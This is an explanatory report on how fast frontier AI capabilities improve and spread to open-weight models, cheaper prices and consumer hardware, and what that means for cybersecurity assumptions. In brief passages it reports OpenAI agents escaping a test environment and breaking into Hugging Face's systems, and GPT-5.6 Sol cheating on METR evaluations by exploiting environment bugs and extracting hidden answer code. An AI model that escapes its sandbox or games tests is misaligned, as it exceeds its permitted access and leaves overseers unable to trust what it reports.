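# How fast frontier AI capabilities spread, and how long security assumptions last

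## What frontier models, open weights and security assumptions are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models, and people use them to write software, answer questions and carry out research. The abilities that make a model good at writing software also help it find weaknesses in software, which is of interest to both defenders and attackers of computer systems. A new ability tends to appear first in one company's best model, and later in cheaper models and in models that anyone can download and run without supervision. Many defences rely on attackers lacking such an ability, so how long those defences work depends on how quickly attackers get it.

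*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, but it can still do everything it could at release.

### Weights

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The trained weights then turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored as files that can be copied for almost nothing.

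The weights of a closed model stay on computers that its developer controls. A user sends a request and receives an answer, and both pass through whatever filters and monitoring the developer has installed. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples, but the customer does not receive the resulting weights.

Users of an open-weight model have its weights and can run it on their own computers or rented ones. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, points out that this helps organisations with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, because they need not share anything with the developer. However, the developer cannot see misuse. Users can fine-tune the model for any purpose, pass on copies, and undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety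 Report 2026* expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but raises concern about highly motivated users. Anyone who succeeds can publish the altered model for others to use.

Nobody can recall weights after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has the files can put them up elsewhere. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, contrasts this with the position of a closed developer, who can still update a filter, revoke an account or shut the whole system down. A developer of open-weight models can publish a corrected version, but users of the old one are free to ignore it. (People often call these models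 open source. Most are not, since their developers keep back the training code and data.)

### Three senses of "available"

Anyone can use most closed models through a chat application or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Attackers can open accounts too, but they work under the developer's safeguards and lose access if the developer notices them.

Under restricted access, only users whom the developer has vetted can use a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way, through a partner programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Hephaestus* (2026), the model's offensive cyber capability was strong enough to justify the restriction. An outsider who wants that capability must get past the vetting, steal somebody's access or wait for another model that has it.

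An open-weight model is available as a file that anyone can keep. Running it still takes suitable hardware, but no account and no permission.

These arrangements differ in who gets the capability and what they can do with it, but discussions of openness often leave out who gets it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from fully closed models to models with public weights, data and code, but none for a service limited to vetted users. For a defender, the date when a vetted bank can use a model is distinct from the date when a criminal can keep a copy.

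Attackers could steal a closed model's weights, so the model could spread without its developer deciding to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that current AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits, zero-days and patches

Four terms from computer security recur throughout the subject.

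- A vulnerability is, in the words of NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* (NIST is the US standards institute), a weakness "that could be exploited or triggered by a threat source".
- An exploit is a program or input that uses such a flaw to make software do what it should not allow.
- A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed, so that defenders have had zero days to respond.
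- A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, on those machines whose owners install it.

Attackers can therefore either find a zero-day, which is usually hard, or target machines that have not installed the patch for a known flaw.

### The four parts of a security assumption

A defence relies on security assumptions, which are claims about what attackers can do, how quickly and at what cost. To state one fully, a planner has to name the attacker and the skill, money and time the attack needs. A RAND scale combines all four. Nevo and colleagues designed it for the theft of model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the theft of AI research secrets.

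| Attacker | People and skill | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional, acting opportunistically | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Cybercrime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million |
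| Most capable state, top priority | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The third level also includes disgruntled employees, who have less money and skill than a syndicate but start with inside access. Budgets rise much faster than time from level to level. A lone professional has weeks and a syndicate has months, but the syndicate's budget is a hundred times larger. If an attack became a hundred times cheaper, a lone professional could afford the syndicate's operation, provided it also no longer needed ten experienced people.

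Zhang prefers a finer division into six attributes, which separates general technical skill from knowledge of the particular field and treats organisation and infrastructure on their own. Four parts are enough here, but all four need to be specified, and Zhang's survey of twelve AI developers' safety policies shows that developers often leave some out. Magic, a developer of coding models, describes an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate. Microsoft refers only to a "low-skilled actor", and nobody can test a claim about such an actor until someone defines how much skill counts as low. Five of the twelve describe no attacker at all for cyber misuse.

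Working defenders seldom write their assumptions out in this form. They say things like "only states can mount this attack", which names the attacker but leaves the rest to be inferred from what states have and others lack. RAND's 2024 study gives this claim some support. Its experts judged that eight of 38 ways to steal model weights were probably feasible for states and probably infeasible for amateurs, professionals and syndicates. The assumption depends on what these weaker attackers can't do, and the experts agreed more closely about them than about states. But the scores describe feasibility in 2024, and RAND warns that it might change substantially for some attacks.

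The assumption that "an exploit takes an expert weeks" specifies the skill and time an attack requires. The cost is roughly the expert's wages for that time, and the attacker could be anyone who can hire one. Meta's safety policy uses a similar measure when it refers to what teams of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find.

The maintenance rule "a fix can wait 30 days" contains an unstated security assumption. It is safe only if nobody who matters can study the published patch, build an exploit and reach the unpatched machine within 30 days. In *Scaling Intelligence*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that American cyber security has rested for thirty years on such unwritten assumptions, including that sophisticated attacks would stay expensive. He also argues that organisations built their patching routines for human speed. He proposes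 a written register of assumptions, which a company's board would review every year. The register seems sensible, but a yearly review looks slow for any assumption that depends on attackers lacking a frontier model, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to an estimate repeated in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

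### Three ways an assumption fails

A security assumption can fail because the best models improve. An attack that took an expert weeks now takes anyone with access to the model an afternoon. RAND's experiments suggest that attacks already require less skill. In an earlier study, people attempting offensive cyber tasks generally struggled even with AI assistance. The gain from it was statistically insignificant, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then compared humans with AI agents, which are models that operate software tools and carry out many steps on their own. It concluded that the AI capabilities of April 2026 made offensive cyber operations much more accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

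A security assumption can also fail because a capability spreads, even if the frontier does not advance. Suppose one closed model can build a certain exploit, and its developer gives access only to vetted users. The assumption that "only states and a few companies can do this" may then hold for months, and defenders have that time to prepare. It becomes false when an open-weight model can build the exploit too, even if the original model has not changed.

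The remaining possibility is that use gets cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, holds that the marginal cost of a sophisticated intrusion attempt is falling fast. Cost matters so much because attackers can try repeatedly. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and the 2024 study notes that the chance of at least one success is higher when many are likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, an attacker with budget *B* can make *B*/*c* attempts, and the chance that at least one works is

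1 − (1 − *p*)^(*B*/*c*).

If *p* is 1%, to take an illustrative figure, and the lone professional has $10,000 to spend, attempts at $1,000 each allow ten tries and give about a 10% chance of success. At $100 an attempt the chance is 63%, and at $10 it exceeds 99.9%, though the model is no better at the task. The formula overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that attempts are independent, whereas a model that fails once will often fail again in the same way. If the target has no flaw that the model can find, *p* is zero and more attempts will not help. Similarly, *Sovereign by necessity* argues that in practice AI scales up the exploitation of existing gaps but does not yet create access where an organisation keeps its systems in good order.

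Planners who estimate the cost of an attack need to distinguish between the cost of acquiring the tools and the cost of reusing them. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a certain exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already owns the tools pays far less for its next attack because it can reuse them. A downloaded model puts poorer attackers in a somewhat similar position, except that somebody else paid for the development.

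Attackers' lack of skill or money does not protect every system. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged some attacks feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks exploit the defender's own mistakes. AI can make such mistakes easier to find, but the assumption that these attacks require rare expertise was already false.

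### The Los Alamos argument

The broadest version of the claim that AI invalidates the assumptions behind existing defences comes from Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that defence planning has relied on the United States developing its defences in step with the progress of science and technology, which sets an adversary's options. For example, construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Planning for these submarines requires a forecast of what adversaries will be able to do decades from now.

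Their evidence that the clocks have diverged is that forecasts based on past trends would have been wrong. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, until the 2070s. They also cite an AI method that made weather simulation 45,000 times faster, a gain that faster hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045.

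The paper also argues that AI reduces the talent, material and time that a potent threat requires, while safeguards are brittle, open models are not far behind industry's, and no country controls what others release. Its example of falling costs is a team of half a dozen mathematicians looking for a way to break a code, at perhaps a million dollars for each long-shot idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. They would be worth running even if each attempt had only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success.

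That comparison is loose because it sets ideas that experts consider promising against whatever the agents produce. As the paper makes clear, it also applies only where answers are easy to check. The forecasting examples come from specialised scientific models. They show that extrapolation failed in those fields, but not that any particular defence has failed. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that, as of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough with the potential to undermine US military superiority, and did not think that AI yet enabled small groups to threaten a nation's survival. They add, correctly, that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret, which makes the claim hard to test from outside. The paper is also partly a case for investment in their own laboratories, where they want to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science".

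The argument therefore gives a stronger reason to examine security assumptions than to conclude that they have already failed. The practical hope is that laboratories might give decision-makers a usable warning during what *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* calls the critical window between the creation of powerful AI and its widespread proliferation. The paper does not specify how long that window would last.

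## Who can use frontier models now, and at what cost

The length of that window depends partly on how many people already use frontier models and what they cost to use. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The share of US firms using AI in any business function also rose, from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026. These figures come from the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the main American series on firms' AI use. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, so the survey's earlier figures are not comparable.

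### How many models have reached GPT-4's scale

The number of large models has also grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was the first model above 10^25. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 such models, which its *Data on AI Models* describes as "over 30". Twelve developers made them, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19. The 33 include three video generators and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

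The count is approximate because many developers do not disclose how much computing they used. Epoch inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose training compute was known. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models belong in the count.

Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, and only a projection is available for later dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten times higher, by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario gives about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80.

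However, these figures count large training runs, and matching GPT-4 no longer requires one. Microsoft's Phi 4, which has about 15 billion parameters (or weights), scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, in December 2024. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4's score at 33%. More models can therefore do what GPT-4 did than the list of 33 models suggests.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

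Developers charge for models by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Epoch AI combined input and output token prices in a 3:1 ratio and tracked the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score over time. In November 2022, GPT-3.5's score on a general-knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, exceeded that score for $0.07, a nearly 300-fold drop. Half of the proportional fall came in the first year, when GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 in March 2023 and $0.75 that November.

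Epoch repeated the exercise for six benchmarks and several levels of performance, and fitted an exponential trend to each. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. Using only models from January 2024 onwards raised the median to 200, but a trend over such a short period may not last. The study excluded reasoning models because they generate many extra tokens of intermediate working before they answer, which makes a low price per token misleading.

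Prices for frontier models themselves have fallen much more slowly. The original GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, using Epoch's 3:1 ratio of input to output tokens. On the same basis, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $11.25, at the list prices from around July 2026 given in *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on recordings of brain activity.

| Model | Weights | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Combined 3:1 |
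|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 5.00 | 30.00 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 1.50 | 9.00 | 3.38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 0.66 | 3.41 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 0.385 | 2.45 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.435 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.6 Sol costs about 20 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the two are not equally capable. Open weights do not guarantee a low price. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, calculated that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15% cheaper than the closed GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

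### The price of a completed task

An attacker's cost depends on how many tokens it takes to finish a task, which may be many more than a chat uses. An AI agent rereads its instructions and earlier results at every step, so it processes far more input than a chatbot does. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs on a given coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, and that runs that used more tokens were not more likely to succeed.

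Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for token use by calculating what it cost to run each model through a whole benchmark. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · logit(score) + *β*₂ · *t*,

where *t* is time and logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient *β*₂ is the rate at which the price changes for a model of constant quality. Using data from April 2024 to October 2025, and only models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score, they found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. That is very fast, but well below Epoch's median of 50. They attribute the difference to the longer outputs of recent models, a later period and a larger sample.

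Their breakdown by quality matters more for security. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest, so the newest abilities on the market were getting cheaper fastest. The evidence for software engineering is much weaker, because it rests on 19 models and, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, is consistent with no progress. They also found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because people moved to larger models that reason for longer.

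Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is more sceptical. The paper estimates that the price per token across the whole market, holding capability constant, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The data do not establish any decline in the price of completed tasks, but this is weak evidence against a decline because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and says that the new data cannot test it.

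Du (2026) tracks prices by product class in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and finds rates of decline similar to Zhu's. Prices fell 47% a year for economy models, halving every 1.10 years, and 36% a year for mid-range models, halving every 1.55 years.

How long a defence can rely on an attack being too expensive depends on which of these rates applies. Suppose an operation needs $10,000 of model use, the whole budget of a lone professional on RAND's scale. If prices fall tenfold a year, it comes within an amateur's $1,000 budget after one year. If they fall fivefold a year, that takes about 17 months, and if they fall 40% a year, it takes four and a half years. An attacker needs only the cheapest model that can do the job, so the faster rates, which follow the cheapest model at each level, reflect what an attacker would pay better than Zhu's market-wide index does. But the faster rates come mostly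 from exam-style questions, and extending them to long agent tasks is a guess.

Prices may not keep falling. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which would tend to hold prices up.

### Frontier ability on a consumer graphics card

People who own suitable hardware can run models without paying per token. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models matching the frontier of six to twelve months earlier could run on a single RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card that sold for under $2,500.

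Epoch first estimated the largest model that would fit in the graphics card's memory. It assumed that users would compress each weight to about half a byte, which loses some quality, and reserved memory for the text being processed and for the software. This gave a limit of about 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 5090. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best open models under the limit and another to the best models overall, and measured the average gap between the lines.

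| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

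The four measures overlap, and none tests the long agent tasks that most cyber operations require. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. Memory is also a tighter constraint than the headline result suggests. Epoch allowed for 8,000 tokens of text, but reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. That much text would need about 15 gibibytes of memory rather than 6.6, which would reduce the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters to roughly 25 billion.

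It is unclear whether the finding still holds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the organisation's research to the end of October 2026, includes no update to it. Developers still release models small enough for consumer cards. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) tested two of them, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. But the strongest open-weight models are now too large for such cards. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At half a byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of more than 40 RTX 5090s.

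*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk by an advocate of running AI locally, forecast that in roughly 18 months a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the consumer card would be nearly two years behind the frontier. This is one practitioner's forecast, not a measurement, but an advocate of local AI has reason to be optimistic, so the actual lag may be longer. The "within a year" result is best read as applying to exam-style benchmarks in 2025.

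A criminal group can rent larger machines and run the full model instead of using a gaming card, but the company renting them out might notice.

### Firms' use of open-weight models

The evidence on businesses is thin and mostly about intentions. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports a survey by Capgemini, a consulting firm that sells AI services, in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to increase their use of cheaper open-weight models over the next year. The figure does not show how much these companies already use open-weight models, and it would include a company planning only to expand a small trial slightly.

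Some companies have already moved some work from closed models to open-weight ones. Revolut, a European online bank, said that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. The German software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with open-weight ones. Companies with large savings are the most likely to announce them, so Revolut's 90% is probably not typical. Still, the two cases show that open-weight models can do commercial work for which firms previously paid closed developers.

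### Who is still excluded

Some developers restrict access by country. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in China or Russia. The restriction covers only their closed models, and people in both countries can download open-weight ones.

Vetting excludes others, including some defenders. A company outside Anthropic's partner programme could not use Claude Mythos Preview at any price. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones.

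Price is a weaker barrier. With $1,000, an amateur can buy about 89 million tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol or 1.8 billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro at the list prices above. That is far more than anyone needs for conversation, but long agent runs can use it up. When Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in October 2026, each working Firefox exploit cost roughly $1,000.

The number of users is therefore a poor guide to who can use the most dangerous abilities. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are subject to OpenAI's safeguards, and many of them never use its strongest model. Another hundred million users would hardly change what attackers can do, but one open-weight release might change it a great deal, even if only a few hundred people ran the model, because any of them could remove the safeguards. Security assumptions depend on how many people can use a particular ability without safeguards,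 and nobody can count those people once the weights are public.

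## How fast the best models improve

The AI abilities available to people keep growing, and researchers mostly track that growth in two ways. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies an approach like METR's to cyber attacks, and new models have repeatedly exceeded the trend it estimated.

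### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that software can check. METR first has contractors attempt each task as fast as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, and have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of the people who checked the task for faults. An AI agent then attempts every task six times.

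METR next fits a curve to each model's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the task's length for a human and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

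The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.6, so the model's success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. Extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

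Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar that doesn't measure reliability. This is a good objection if the question is whether a model can replace an employee. It is weaker for attackers, who can often try again, although a failed attempt may alert the target.

METR's results for GPT-5 confirm that repeated attempts are not independent. The model had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

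### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR has since added two important estimates, for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in November.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
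| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figures depend on the tasks in the test suite. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

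A more serious problem is that METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks in its original suite took people at most 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

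Cheating makes the measurement harder still. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating. A model that gets the answer by exploiting the test environment has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at exploiting software, which matters for security planning.

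On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the ceiling by publishing results from an extended suite of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the finding that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, understandably, since a single timed attempt would take an expert a week. This makes the newest result less certain than the older ones.

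The suite also includes a few tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of them good enough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar.

### Rival doubling times

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up since 2024. Several other figures are now in circulation. AISI calculated one of them from METR's data, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

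| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Period | Data and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | 3-fold | 2019 to early 2025 | METR's original suite, 50% |
| 131 days | 7-fold | 2023 to January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, 50% |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 2024 to January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, 50% |
| 4.2 months | 7-fold | Late 2024 to spring 2026, without Mythos Preview | METR's horizons, fitted by AISI, 80% |
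| 3.6 months | 10-fold | Up to November 2026 | METR's extended suite |

Faisal gives no success rate for the 3.6-month figure, but METR's headline figures normally use 50%. Including Mythos Preview shortens AISI's figure from 4.2 months to 4.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. If growth had been perfectly steady, every starting date would give the same doubling time. Instead, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, so growth has sped up, the last few models scored high by chance, or, probably, both. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%. The 89-day figure also predates the March correction, which lowered recent values and made the trend line less steep.

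The time horizon METR measured rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to a working week for Astra. That is about nine doublings in 42 months, or one every four and a half months, though METR measured the two models on different tasks. A doubling time of about four months therefore looks like the best single figure for the period since 2024. Seven months is too long for that period, and 89 days is probably too short.

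Errors in the human times affect this rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating those times as exact. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which would change the slope, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

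Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance, because its human sample is small and biased and its tasks are unrealistic. He cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: software scores every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as 12 hours of an employee's work, but weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, since METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from very different starting levels.

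### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. Epoch AI collects many models' scores on many benchmarks and fits them all at once with a formula that resembles those used to grade school examinations:

expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = *σ*(*α*_*b* · (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)),

where *σ* is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model gains more credit for a good score on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. Not every model has to take every test, provided that enough of them overlap to connect the scores. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The points have no meaning outside this scale.

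The best models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3, and its page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch's own trend estimates for the period since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

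This steady climb is compatible with the dramatic time horizons, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so linear growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.0 to 4.3 months, which is close to what AISI found in METR's data.

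Whether improvement looks steady therefore depends on the scale as much as on the models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, so a rise from 130 to 135 may not be the same size as one from 160 to 165. The same is true of time horizons. Nobody has shown that going from four minutes to eight is as large an improvement as going from four days to eight.

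Whether the pace has risen again since late 2025 is disputed. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses scores estimated by eye from a chart of Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, at about 161. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. METR then examined the company over 11 weeks, with some access to data on unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

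That estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leaders. Security depends on the best model from any company, so the more relevant figure is 1.4, a modest acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

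### Benchmarks and real work

Both measures use tests whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* instead looks at real work that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

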